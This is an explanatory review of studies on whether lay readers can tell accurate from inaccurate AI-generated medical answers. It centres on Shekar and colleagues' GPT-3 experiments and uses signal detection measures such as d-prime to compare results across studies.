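# Can lay readers detect errors in AI-generated medical answers?

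## What it means to detect an error in a medical answer

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and can write answers to questions. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on LLMs, and many people now ask them health questions without a doctor there to check the answers. Since about 2023, researchers have tested how lay readers, meaning people without medical training, handle these answers, and especially whether they can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The results conflict, partly because studies with very similar titles measure different things.

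A user of HealthTap, an online service where registered physicians answer the public's questions, asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema. The physician answered no. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) put the same question to GPT-3, an early LLM, which answered that the surgery might improve the condition, "but this is not guaranteed". Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin, usually after a lung has collapsed, and doctors treat it with a drainage tube between the ribs. Lung reduction surgery is for a different disease, also called emphysema, which destroys air sacs inside the lung.

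Little in GPT-3's answer would help a lay reader reject it. The answer is a single grammatical sentence with little room for contradiction, and the hedge at the end sounds like an expert's caution. Lung surgery is even a sensible guess for something called emphysema. To catch the mistake, a reader has to know that there are two conditions called emphysema, look the matter up, or have the physician's reply alongside. A reader who relies on the physician's reply has only found a disagreement and must still decide whom to believe. Polished writing is also a poor guide to accuracy. In another pair from the same collection, about taping a football player's fingers, the physician's reply is full of misspellings but includes a warning about cutting off the circulation, which GPT-3's clean reply lacks.

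### What the studies measure

The best-known early study had no lay raters. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, drew 195 questions at random from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians reply to the public, and had ChatGPT answer each one as well. Three licensed health professionals per question compared the two replies without knowing the source of either. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good, against 22.1% of the physicians', and found them far more empathetic; the chatbot's replies were also about four times as long. Ayers and colleagues point out that the raters were coauthors of the paper, nobody scored accuracy separately, and no patients took part. The result did not carry over to harder questions. In *Human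 vs. artificial intelligence*, which covers complex drug-therapy queries from health professionals, evaluators found factually wrong information three to eight times as often in the chatbot's answers as in the physicians'. The professionals' preference in the AskDocs study is some evidence that ChatGPT's replies were decent, but it doesn't show whether patients could have identified the bad ones.

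Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, later used 65 of the same exchanges in a study of 1,454 online participants. Each participant read one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated it. On a five-point scale of trust, the chatbot's replies averaged 3.58 when participants believed a chatbot had written them and 3.94 when they believed a physician had. The physicians' replies averaged 2.76 and 3.12, respectively. These averages measure the *level of trust*, or how far people believe what they read. Nobody had sorted the 65 replies into right and wrong, so the averages don't show whether participants trusted the right ones. High trust is good judgment when the answers are good. Overtrust, a term used in the title of Shekar and colleagues' *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), means more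 trust than an answer's accuracy warrants, so establishing it requires knowing how accurate the answer is.

The most important quantity here is *discrimination*, which is how much more often readers accept accurate answers than inaccurate ones. To measure it, researchers need answers of both kinds, each labeled for accuracy, usually by physicians. Shekar and colleagues had such labels. They asked participants whether each response was valid, yes or no, and separately how strongly they agreed that it was trustworthy.

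A different task, *source identification*, is to guess whether a doctor or an AI wrote the answer. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) gave people ten patient questions, each with one reply. They told participants that a human had written five of the replies and a chatbot the other five, and paid a bonus for correct guesses. The 392 participants in the analysis identified 65.5% of the chatbot's replies and 65.1% of the human ones. Nov and colleagues deliberately did not check whether the replies were accurate. They found no significant correlation between participants' trust in health chatbots and their skill at identifying the source. Evidence that people can't tell an AI's answers from a doctor's doesn't show that they can't spot the AI's mistakes, though the two claims appear close together in the abstract of Shekar and colleagues. A chatbot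 may write its right and wrong answers in much the same style, so a reader who recognised the chatbot every time could still believe its wrong answers.

Another measure is the *intention to act*. Shekar and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow the advice, search for more information, or seek medical attention. Each question told participants to imagine they were asking their own doctor, which may have raised their stated willingness to follow the advice. Their answers were also about an imagined illness, so they only predict what people would do when sick. Intention can also differ from belief. Someone who believed GPT-3 about lung surgery would presumably raise it with a surgeon, who would correct them, but a false belief about how many tablets to take at home would meet no such check.

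### Putting a number on discrimination

Let A be the acceptance rate for accurate answers, meaning the share that readers judge valid, and E the acceptance rate for inaccurate ones. The simplest measure of discrimination is A − E, which is zero when readers accept wrong answers as often as right ones and 100 percentage points when they accept every right answer and no wrong ones.

The table shows two invented groups that each judge 100 accurate and 100 inaccurate answers. The text below explains the last two columns.

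| | A | E | Overall acceptance | A − E | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 95% | 65% | 80% | 30 points | 1.26 | −1.02 |
| Group 2 | 82% | 78% | 80% | 4 points | 0.14 | −0.84 |

Both groups accept 160 answers out of 200. Group 1 rejects 35 of the wrong answers and five of the right ones, while group 2 rejects 22 wrong answers and 18 right ones, which is close to rejecting at random. A study that reported only the level of trust would not show this difference.

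D-prime and c come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how an observer makes yes-or-no judgments from uncertain evidence. The theory supposes that each answer leaves the reader with an impression of soundness, stronger or weaker, and that the reader accepts the answer when the impression passes some threshold. The impressions from accurate answers form one bell curve and those from inaccurate answers form another. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which in the notation used here are:

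d-prime = z(A) − z(E)

c = −(z(A) + z(E)) / 2

The function z gives the point on the standard bell curve with a given share of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. For group 1, z(95%) − z(65%) is 1.645 − 0.385, or 1.26.

The criterion measures response bias, a reader's general readiness to accept answers, right or wrong. A negative c means that the reader accepts easily, and a positive c means that the reader takes some convincing. Both invented groups accept easily. (Some authors treat the error, rather than the accurate answer, as the thing to detect. D-prime then comes out the same and c changes sign.)

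The gap A − E can grow even when readers get no better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Suppose a warning label makes group 1 warier, and it now accepts 81% of the accurate answers and 35% of the inaccurate ones. The gap has grown from 30 points to 46, but d-prime is still 1.26. The readers have only moved their threshold, and c has gone from −1.02 to −0.25. The warning may still be worth having, since readers reject 30 more of every 100 inaccurate answers, though they also reject 14 more of every 100 accurate ones.

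That calculation assumes that a change in bias moves the threshold but leaves d-prime, the distance between the curves, unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests this assumption on language models that had to judge whether a text was AI-written. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the threshold reliably in 42 of 72 comparisons. D-prime also changed, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. The assumption therefore held approximately for language models on a different task. It remains an assumption for patients reading about their own symptoms, so small differences in d-prime are somewhat suspect.

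Percentage correct is a worse measure than either of these. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) points out that when one class of answer is much more common, AI systems that check clinical text can achieve high accuracy through bias alone. The same is true of people. A reader who sees 90 right answers and ten wrong ones, and believes them all, scores 90% without catching an error, and would score even higher if the chatbot made fewer errors.

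A published d-prime value can be interpreted only alongside the task it measures. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses d-prime for telling AI teammates from human ones, and the rates that Nov and colleagues report convert to a d-prime of about 0.8. Both uses concern detecting the source, not errors. Calculating d-prime is also a problem when a reader accepts every answer, as lay readers often do with a short list, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual remedy, which *Socially fluent AI* also applies, is to add half a response to the count and one to the total, so that three acceptances out of three become 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. With so few answers per person, this correction strongly affects individual scores, so a rate pooled over many readers is safer than any one reader's score.

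### Where accuracy labels come from

A and E are only as reliable as the labels. Shekar and colleagues asked four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, to grade 150 GPT-3 answers. For accuracy, each physician could choose "Yes" (3 points) if everything in the answer was accurate and up to date, "Maybe" (2 points) if some of it was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation, or "No" (1 point) if it included inaccurate information. Answers with a total of 10 or more points were labeled "High Accuracy" (56%) and the rest "Low Accuracy" (44%).

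One Yes and three Maybes total 9 points, so an answer can be classed as inaccurate even if no physician found anything false in it. Three Yeses and a No total 10, which is enough points for the accurate class, but the written rule in the main text excludes any answer with a No from that class.

An answer can be entirely true and still do harm by leaving something out, as with advice on taping fingers that never mentions circulation. The physicians graded completeness separately from accuracy because Shekar and colleagues reasoned that a physician might otherwise hesitate to call an answer accurate when it left out other treatments. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* goes further and splits the verdict into ten domains, which can show weaknesses that a single label would hide. On health questions from Reddit, assessors broadly agreed more than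 90% of the time that Gemini 2.5 Pro met the standard in each of nine domains, and GPT-5 in each of seven. Both fell short on referencing, and GPT-5 also fell short on empathy and recognising uncertainty.

"Inaccurate" can therefore mean false, incomplete or merely doubtful, and it isn't fair to expect the same of a lay reader in each case. Someone who accepts an answer that three physicians thought debatable has not missed an error in the way that someone who accepts lung surgery for trapped air has. (Shekar and colleagues print the lung-surgery pair as an example without showing its grade.)

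Grades can also depend on whether the graders know who wrote an answer. The four physicians knew that an AI had written the answers. In a further round, six other physicians graded the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, and Shekar and colleagues compared their grades with those of three of the original four. Three physicians graded each answer in each round, so totals ran from 3 to 9, and a total of at least 7 counted as high accuracy. The AI's answers averaged 8.11 from physicians who did not know the source and 7.00, the cut-off, from those who did. The doctors' answers averaged 8.24 and 8.12. The two panels were different people, but their grades for the doctors' answers were so close that a generally stricter panel is unlikely to explain the AI's lower grades. Some of the answers labelled low-accuracy would probably have been graded high-accuracy by physicians who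 did not know the source.

Mislabelled answers make readers seem worse at detecting errors than they are. Suppose readers accept 95% of accurate answers and 50% of inaccurate ones, but a third of the answers labelled inaccurate are in fact accurate. Readers would then accept 65% of the answers labelled inaccurate. Their results would match those of group 1 in the table, with a gap of 30 percentage points between the two acceptance rates instead of the true 45.

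## The main experiment: doctors' answers against accurate and inaccurate AI answers

Shekar and colleagues used the physicians' labels in three experiments on how lay readers judge answers of known accuracy. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, 25 from each of six areas of medicine, along with a physician's posted reply to each. GPT-3, on its default settings, wrote one answer per question. Based on the four physicians' grades, 84 of its answers were of high accuracy and 66 of low accuracy (called accurate and inaccurate here). The experiments used 30 doctors' replies, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones.

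GPT-3 answered each question only once, so its accurate and inaccurate answers respond to different questions. Some of the difference in ratings could therefore come from the questions, since the ones GPT-3 got wrong may have been more obscure. Participants reported understanding both sets of questions about equally well, but a person can understand a question without knowing what a sensible answer would look like. A better test would give readers a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

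The participants came from Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. About 100 took part in each experiment, and each read ten answers picked at random from the 90. Each experiment therefore produced about 320 ratings for each type of answer, but these covered only 30 texts, each read by ten or eleven people. Participants only had to be over 18 and fluent in English, so a few may have had medical training. The participants were also young. In Experiment 2, 83 of the 96 were under 50 and only one was 65 or older, although older people tend to have more illnesses to ask about.

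In Experiment 1, 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the accurate AI answers and 50% of the inaccurate ones, which is close to chance. They were no better at recognising the AI when its answer was inaccurate, so the inaccuracies didn't help them identify it. Participants were still fairly confident, averaging between 3.77 and 4.02 on a five-point scale for every type of answer, and their confidence hardly differed between right and wrong guesses. In a study by Nov and colleagues, participants could earn a bonus and did better, guessing correctly about 65% of the time.

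Experiment 2 is the important one for error detection. Its 96 participants did not know whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They judged whether each answer was valid, yes or no, and then rated it on five-point scales, where 5 meant strong agreement. The results below are from Shekar and colleagues, and the last column compares accurate with inaccurate AI answers.

| | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Doctors | p |
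|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (share saying yes) | 95% | 87% | 81% | 0.12 |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 | 0.16 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 | 0.18 |
| I understand the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 | 0.39 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 | – |
| Would search for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 | – |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 | – |

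A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of answer made the same impression, and researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. The last three rows have no p-value for this pair because a preliminary test of all three types of answer found no significant difference (p = 0.094 for following the advice, 0.10 for searching and 0.26 for seeking medical attention).

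### Which comparison tests error detection

Shekar and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Participants rated accurate AI answers significantly higher than doctors' answers for validity (p = 0.011), trust (p = 0.005) and completeness (p = 0.004). They also rated inaccurate AI answers slightly higher than the doctors', but the difference was not significant. This is the basis for the claim in the 2024 version's title that people see AI answers as no less valid than doctors' despite the AI's low accuracy.

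Comparing inaccurate AI answers with doctors' replies can't show whether readers detect errors. For example, readers might accept 95% of accurate AI answers, 40% of inaccurate ones and, because the doctors type badly, 40% of doctors' replies. The last two rates would be equal, even though these readers would be rather good at catching the AI's mistakes.

The comparison that tests error detection is between accurate and inaccurate AI answers, because the same program wrote both. The p-values for this comparison are in the supplement, and the main text does not discuss them.

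The participants accepted 95% of the accurate answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones, so they were only weakly able to tell them apart. Their d-prime, a measure of discrimination that allows for response bias, is 1.645 − 1.126, or about 0.52. (Both percentages are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.59.) The criterion c is −1.39, which indicates a strong bias towards accepting answers. Given equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate answers, these readers would judge 54% of them correctly, compared with 60% if they had the same d-prime and no bias.

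Such a weak ability to detect errors has very little practical benefit. If a reader with these acceptance rates discarded every GPT-3 answer that seemed invalid, the share of inaccurate answers among those left would fall only from 44% to 42%. About two in three of the discarded answers would be inaccurate, but the reader would discard too few to make much difference.

Experiment 3, which tested the effect of labelling the source of an answer, also provides a check on these figures. Its 100 new participants were told, at random, that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels made little difference, with two exceptions. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when these were labelled "doctor" (4.55) than with either of the other labels (4.10), and they trusted the doctors' own replies more under "doctor" than under "doctor assisted by AI". No label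 significantly changed their trust in inaccurate AI answers.

Averaged over the three labels, participants in Experiment 3 accepted 95.4% of the accurate AI answers and 87.8% of the inaccurate ones. D-prime was again 0.52. The small gap in Experiment 2 was therefore probably not due to the particular participants, but it may have been due to the particular answers, because both experiments used the same ones.

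### What the non-significant differences mean

The 8-point gap is not statistically significant, which means the data are compatible with no difference between accurate and inaccurate answers. They may be equally compatible with a large difference, so the result doesn't show that readers were completely unable to tell the two apart.

The reported p-value of 0.12 also includes a correction for multiple comparisons. Shekar and colleagues made three comparisons for each measure (accurate AI with doctors, inaccurate AI with doctors, and accurate with inaccurate AI), and each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive. To correct for this, they used the sequential Bonferroni method, which triples the smallest of the three p-values, doubles the middle one and normally leaves the largest unchanged. For validity, the comparison of accurate with inaccurate AI had the middle p-value. Without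 the doubling it would be 0.06, and a researcher who had planned only this comparison would have had no reason to double it.

A p-value of 0.06 for a gap of 8 points implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 16 points (back-calculated from rounded figures). At the bottom of that range, readers can't detect errors. At the top, they accept 79% of inaccurate answers and 95% of accurate ones, so they detect some errors but still trust the answers too much. The experiment was too small to show which is nearer the truth. Its statistical model also treated yes-or-no verdicts as scores on a continuous scale, which works poorly when nearly everyone says yes.

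The other ratings suggest that readers were slightly suspicious of the inaccurate answers. Participants trusted the accurate answers more, found them more complete and were more willing to follow them. After inaccurate answers, they were more inclined to look for further information and to seek medical attention. These differences are not independent evidence, because the same people rated the same texts. They are also small, and the difference in trust was 0.20 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

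The claim that readers judged inaccurate AI answers to be as good as doctors' answers has the same weakness. The inaccurate AI answers scored 6 points higher on validity (p = 0.28), but the data are compatible with anything from about 5 points lower to more than 15 points higher. To show equality, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would treat as negligible and then show that the data rule out anything larger. Shekar and colleagues did not run such a test.

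They also state the result more strongly in some places than in others. One of their headings describes low-accuracy answers as "deemed more trustworthy", though they acknowledge in the discussion under it that the lead over doctors was not significant. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) went further, reporting that the preference for AI over doctors "held up even when the AI's guidance was incorrect", although the experiment established that preference only for accurate answers.

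The strongest evidence of overtrust in the study is the rate at which readers accepted inaccurate answers, which does not depend on any of these comparisons. When asked "Is this a valid response?", they said yes to 87% of the inaccurate answers in Experiment 2 and about 88% in Experiment 3. The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody told participants what "valid" meant. Some may have taken it to mean a reasonable reply to the question. GPT-3's answer about lung surgery is valid in that sense, so a participant could have said yes to it without judging its facts to be correct. The trust ratings are less open to this objection, and they were also high, at 4.06 out of 5 for the inaccurate answers.

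### Whether the inaccurate answers were inaccurate

The labels are a second reason to doubt the 87%. An answer could count as inaccurate without containing anything false, and the physicians who graded the answers knew that an AI had written them.

Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians grade the answers without knowing the source. Three graded the AI's answers to half of the 150 questions and the doctors' answers to the rest, and the other three did the reverse, so nobody saw both answers to the same question. The six physicians' ratings of the AI and the doctors did not differ significantly for accuracy (p = 0.23) or completeness (p = 0.27). The physicians who knew the source rated the AI lower for completeness as well as accuracy, with an average of 6.29 out of 9 against 7.29 for the doctors.

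The physicians who graded blind gave the AI's answers an average of 8.11 out of 9, with a standard deviation of 0.96. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far to one side of its mean, no more than about 17% of the answers can have scored below 7, the cut-off for high accuracy with three graders. So at least 40 of the 66 answers labelled inaccurate would have passed as accurate with these physicians. Part of the discrepancy is due to the cut-offs. With three graders, one "yes" and two "maybes" were enough to pass, while with four graders an answer needed at least two "yes" votes.

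It is unclear which set of grades is more accurate. Shekar and colleagues interpret the difference as bias against AI, but physicians who knew they were reading an AI's answers may have looked harder and found real faults that the blinded physicians missed. The study did not check the disputed answers against clinical guidelines, which would be needed to settle the question. If the physicians who knew the source were right, the faults were subtle enough for other doctors to miss, and it would be unreasonable to expect lay readers to catch them.

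Wrong labels could account for much of the readers' apparent failure to discriminate, but they are unlikely to account for the overtrust. Suppose the blinded physicians were right and 60% of the answers labelled inaccurate were really fine. If readers accepted 95% of those, as they did with other accurate answers, they must have accepted 75% of the truly inaccurate ones to produce the overall rate of 87%. The gap would then be 20 points instead of 8, and d-prime would be nearly 1. Readers would be considerably better at telling the answers apart, but they would still believe three out of four wrong answers. More than 80% of the "inaccurate" labels would have to be mistaken for readers to have believed only half of the wrong answers.

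This calculation assumes that the 30 inaccurate answers in the experiments are typical of all 66. Shekar and colleagues say only that they used the physicians' ratings to choose the 30. If they picked the lowest-scoring answers, mislabelling is a smaller problem than the calculation suggests.

They list the small number of graders among their limitations but consider it not too critical because they reduced the scores to two categories. The reduction seems to make the problem worse. An answer with two "yes" and two "maybe" votes scores 10 and counts as accurate. If one of those physicians had been slightly less sure, it would have scored 9 and gone into the other category.

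### What the doctors' replies were like

The doctors' replies did worst on most of the ratings, but this reflects the kind of forum post they were writing more than it reflects doctors in general. In InformationWeek's *Ask A Doctor*, HealthTap's chief executive said that the site limited doctors' replies to 400 characters, so a patient had to visit a physician to find out more. In 2015, a critical-care specialist on HealthTap told a user that their concerns would be hard to answer in that space and suggested an appointment. The limit can't always have applied, because the reply about taping fingers is longer than that, but the doctors' replies in the study averaged only 47 words.

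The site's format also makes the doctors' answers look less professional. It seems to put a colon after the opening words of a reply even when the sentence doesn't need one, so the taping advice begins "Tape is usually: Applied one of two ways". Another reply starts by repeating the patient's question in full. A participant who did not know where these texts came from could reasonably have wondered whether a professional had written them.

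The doctors were not trying to replace a consultation. HealthTap's *How do I ask an anonymous question?* tells users that the answers are for information only and directs anyone who wants a diagnosis or treatment plan to a video visit or their own doctor. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* adds that doctors tend to contribute to such forums voluntarily, probably to be useful rather than to give the best or most thorough answer they can. Doctors trying to give their best answer might have scored higher. Shekar and colleagues recognise a related limitation, that a doctor in a clinic would usually ask questions before giving advice.

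This weakens any claim that people prefer an AI's advice to a doctor's, but it doesn't affect the comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers.

### Whether style explains the trust

This experiment can't establish whether readers miss AI's errors because the answers are so well written, since it didn't vary the style of an answer while keeping its content the same. That explanation is popular and may be correct. DHInsights, for example, attributes the danger to the "fluent, confident tone" of language models.

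Shekar and colleagues compared the three types of answer and found no significant differences in length, tone or readability. Doctors' replies averaged 47 words, accurate AI answers 44 and inaccurate ones 40 (p = 0.15). All three scored close to neutral on VADER, a program that measures how positive or negative a text's wording is (p = 0.11). On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which is based on word and sentence length and gives easier texts higher scores, doctors' replies scored 25, accurate AI answers 21 and inaccurate ones 30 (p = 0.25).

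They conclude that language was not a confounding factor. This is too strong, and the participants' ratings are evidence against it. Participants found the AI's answers (4.58 and 4.48) significantly easier to understand than the doctors' (3.97), so something in the writing differed. The three measures would barely detect such a difference. A misspelled word or a misplaced colon has little or no effect on a Flesch score, and none of the measures records whether an answer addresses the question directly or how it orders its information. The null results are also weak evidence because they come from small samples of very uneven texts.

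The physicians' grades provide a better test of the "confident" half of the explanation. The physicians scored each answer for strength, Shekar and colleagues' term for how definite a claim it makes. Those who didn't know the source found almost no difference, giving average scores of 7.65 to the AI's answers and 7.73 to the doctors' (p = 0.57). Those who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less definite. Greater assertiveness therefore probably wasn't why readers favoured GPT-3's answers over the doctors'.

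Clarity is still a plausible partial explanation for the ratings. Accurate and inaccurate AI answers were about equally easy to understand in Experiments 1 and 2. Readers who took clarity as a sign of quality would therefore have accepted both kinds and rated the doctors' answers lower, which is roughly what happened. But readers who judged by something else, such as whether the advice sounded familiar, could have given the same ratings.

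### What the participants said they would do

According to the abstract, participants had a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice and to seek unnecessary medical attention. For inaccurate AI answers, the average ratings were 3.85 for following the advice and 3.66 for seeking attention, both on the side of agreement. The words "harmful" and "unnecessary" are harder to justify, because the physicians graded answers for accuracy, completeness and strength but not for harm, and nobody determined which of the imagined patients needed to see a doctor.

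It is also odd to count seeking medical attention purely as a bad outcome, since a clinic visit or a further search may correct a wrong answer. Participants were at least as inclined to search for more information after an inaccurate answer (3.88) as to follow it (3.85). They could agree to both, and the questionnaire did not cover which they would do first or what they would do if the search contradicted the answer.

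Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that people who imagine being a patient lack the emotional investment of a real patient, who may also know more about the condition. This could shift the results in either direction. A person who has lived with a pacemaker for ten years may well spot a mistake about pacemakers that someone without one would accept, while a frightened person may accept an answer because it offers hope.

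### Whether the result applies to newer models

The study used text-davinci-2, a version of GPT-3 several generations behind the chatbots people use now. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings apply to newer models too, because these have similar architectures and training methods and still make things up. They expect the difficulties they found to persist and possibly grow. They also find it worrying that inaccurate answers from such an old model were already so convincing.

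The argument is about the models, and no data from a second model support it. Newer models still make mistakes, so readers will keep seeing inaccurate answers, though presumably fewer than 44 in every 100. That doesn't show how readers will respond, which depends on what the mistakes look like, and a more capable model may make different kinds of mistakes. One wrong sentence in a long, otherwise sound answer could be harder to notice than a short answer that is entirely wrong. But a longer answer also gives readers more to check, and may include a warning that prompts them to see a doctor.

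Readers' general willingness to accept answers is more likely to carry over to other models than their measured ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (a d-prime of 0.52). That willingness was about the same in two groups of participants and under three different labels, and readers also accepted 81% of doctors' replies that contained typing errors. It doesn't seem specific to GPT-3. The d-prime depends on the particular right and wrong answers readers see, and this experiment used 30 of each from one early model.

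## Other rating studies, and why their results differ

Lay readers did much better with a different set of answers. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 adults 15 short exchanges in which a chatbot advised someone about a health problem. The exchanges covered five problems, with three answers for each, one of them wrong. Participants rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed that the advice was accurate, that the chatbot sounded confident, that they would follow the advice and that they would seek a second opinion.

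The table counts any degree of agreement that the advice was accurate as acceptance. The d-prime values follow from the published counts.

| Problem | Accurate answers accepted | Inaccurate answer accepted | Neutral about inaccurate answer | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 83% | 27% | 31% | 1.57 |
| Rash | 76% | 22% | 20% | 1.48 |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 75% | 36% | 23% | 1.04 |
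| Heartburn | 74% | 11% | 12% | 1.86 |
| Child with high fever | 68% | 17% | 11% | 1.41 |
| All | 75% | 23% | 19% | 1.43 |

The overall d-prime of 1.43 is nearly three times the 0.52 that Shekar and colleagues' participants achieved with GPT-3's answers. Participants accepted every accurate answer more often than any inaccurate one, with 62% accepting the least accepted accurate answer and 36% accepting the most accepted inaccurate one. Chance would separate ten answers from five this completely only about once in 3,000 tries, so these readers could clearly tell the accurate answers in this set from the inaccurate ones.

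They still missed many errors. Depending on the problem, 11% to 36% of them agreed that a wrong answer was accurate. Many others had no opinion, and only 42% disagreed with the wrong answers about chest pain and headache.

Inaccurate advice lowered trust by 2.0 points on the seven-point scale. Average willingness to follow the advice fell by about as much, from 5.1 to 3.1, whereas in the GPT-3 experiment it fell by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Denecke and Gabarron give a 95% confidence interval of 1.88 to 2.14 for the fall in trust, which is too narrow because their model allows for differences between participants but not between answers, and only five answers were wrong. Treating the answers as a sample gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.8 points for the fall in willingness to follow the advice, which is still a large effect.

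Age (p = 0.33), self-rated health literacy (p = 0.23) and previous use of a chatbot for medical advice (p = 0.09) did not significantly predict trust. The literacy result doesn't show whether health literacy helps people catch errors, because the model only estimated whether people with higher literacy gave higher or lower ratings overall. Someone who trusts right answers more and wrong answers less than other people do could have the same average rating. Testing detection would have required a term for the interaction between literacy and accuracy. The sample was also poorly suited to the question, since 109 of the 115 participants felt at least somewhat confident about understanding health information.

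### Tone and disclaimers

Eight of the answers had a confident tone and seven a tentative one. Participants rated the chatbot as about equally confident in both, with averages of 4.9 and 5.0. Denecke and Gabarron conclude that wording alone may not communicate uncertainty.

Their figures suggest another interpretation, that participants gave high confidence ratings to advice they agreed with. If so, the ratings are a poor measure of tone. Accurate answers averaged 5.4 for sounding confident and inaccurate ones 4.0, again with no overlap. The wrong answer about heartburn scored 4.00, the middle of the scale, even though it included the categorical claim "Heartburn is never dangerous".

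Tone made almost no difference to people's willingness to follow accurate advice. Among the wrong answers, however, participants accepted the tentative ones more often (31%) than the confident ones (17%). The wrong answer about headache began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", a claim so weak that it is hard to call false. GPT-3's answer about lung surgery had a similar hedge. But the two tentative answers and three confident ones were about different problems, so the difference may have nothing to do with tone. Experiments that change only the tone are a better test.

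The results for disclaimers are even harder to interpret. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for answers without one. (The 41% is doubtful because it doesn't fit the reported limits on neutral and disagreeing responses.) Six of the ten accurate answers had a disclaimer but only one of the five inaccurate ones did, so comparing answers with and without disclaimers partly means comparing accurate answers with inaccurate ones. The wording also varied, and one disclaimer came with an instruction to call the emergency services. Accuracy may have mattered more than the disclaimer, since about the same share wanted a second opinion after the inaccurate heartburn advice, which had a disclaimer, as after the inaccurate rash advice, which had none.

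### Why readers did better than with GPT-3's answers

Some of the difference in acceptance rates comes from the response format. Shekar and colleagues required a yes or a no, while Denecke and Gabarron's participants could choose a neutral rating. If everyone who chose neutral had said yes instead, acceptance of wrong answers would rise from 23% to 42%. D-prime would fall only from 1.43 to 1.30, so the neutral option can't explain why Denecke and Gabarron's participants were so much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

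(Researchers often split a rating scale in two to calculate d-prime. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* counts ratings of six to ten as acceptance and reports a median of 0.25 for telling real headlines from AI-generated visual misinformation when participants had received no tips.)

The studies also asked different questions. Denecke and Gabarron asked whether the advice was accurate, whereas Shekar and colleagues used the vaguer word "valid". Asking directly about accuracy may make people more wary.

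The order of the exchanges probably also helped participants detect errors. Every participant saw them in the same order. If that order matches the paper's numbering, each wrong answer came between two accurate answers to the same problem. Participants could also go back and change their ratings. They could therefore notice that one answer conflicted with the other two, which a person who asks a chatbot a single question can't do. Participants also seem to have grown warier. Between the first problem and the last, acceptance fell from 83% to 68% for accurate answers and from 27% to 17% for inaccurate ones. D-prime showed no steady trend, so this looks like a shift in threshold, though differences between the problems could also have caused it.

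The most important difference is probably in the errors. GPT-3 made its mistakes while trying to answer questions from the public, some about conditions most people have never heard of. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write inaccurate answers about common symptoms, then judged the accuracy of the results themselves against standard medical knowledge, without having a clinician check them. This casts some doubt on the labels, but it may also have made the task easier, because other people are more likely to spot an error that researchers can identify without a clinician.

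Denecke and Gabarron suggest that readers catch false reassurance more easily for conditions widely known to be dangerous, such as chest pain, than for rashes and heartburn. But their own participants rejected the wrong heartburn answer most often (77%), and the wrong chest-pain answer was one of the two they rejected least often. How extreme the wrong advice was may matter more than how dangerous the condition is.

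The next table shows how much these differences could matter. The second row uses the earlier assumption that 60% of the GPT-3 answers labeled "inaccurate" were actually accurate.

| | Accurate accepted | Inaccurate accepted | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues, as reported | 95% | 87% | 0.52 | −1.39 |
| Shekar and colleagues, corrected for possible mislabelling | 95% | 75% | 0.97 | −1.16 |
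| Denecke and Gabarron, all answers | 75% | 23% | 1.43 | 0.04 |
| Denecke and Gabarron, neutral counted as acceptance | 86% | 42% | 1.30 | −0.45 |
| Denecke and Gabarron, headache answers only | 75% | 36% | 1.04 | −0.15 |

With that correction, the GPT-3 readers discriminated about as well as Denecke and Gabarron's participants did on the headache answers, where the error was hardest to spot. This comparison favours agreement between the studies, because it selects one wrong answer after the fact and assumes a high rate of mislabelling. Still, it shows that the difference in discrimination between the two studies may be much smaller than it appears from their headline results.

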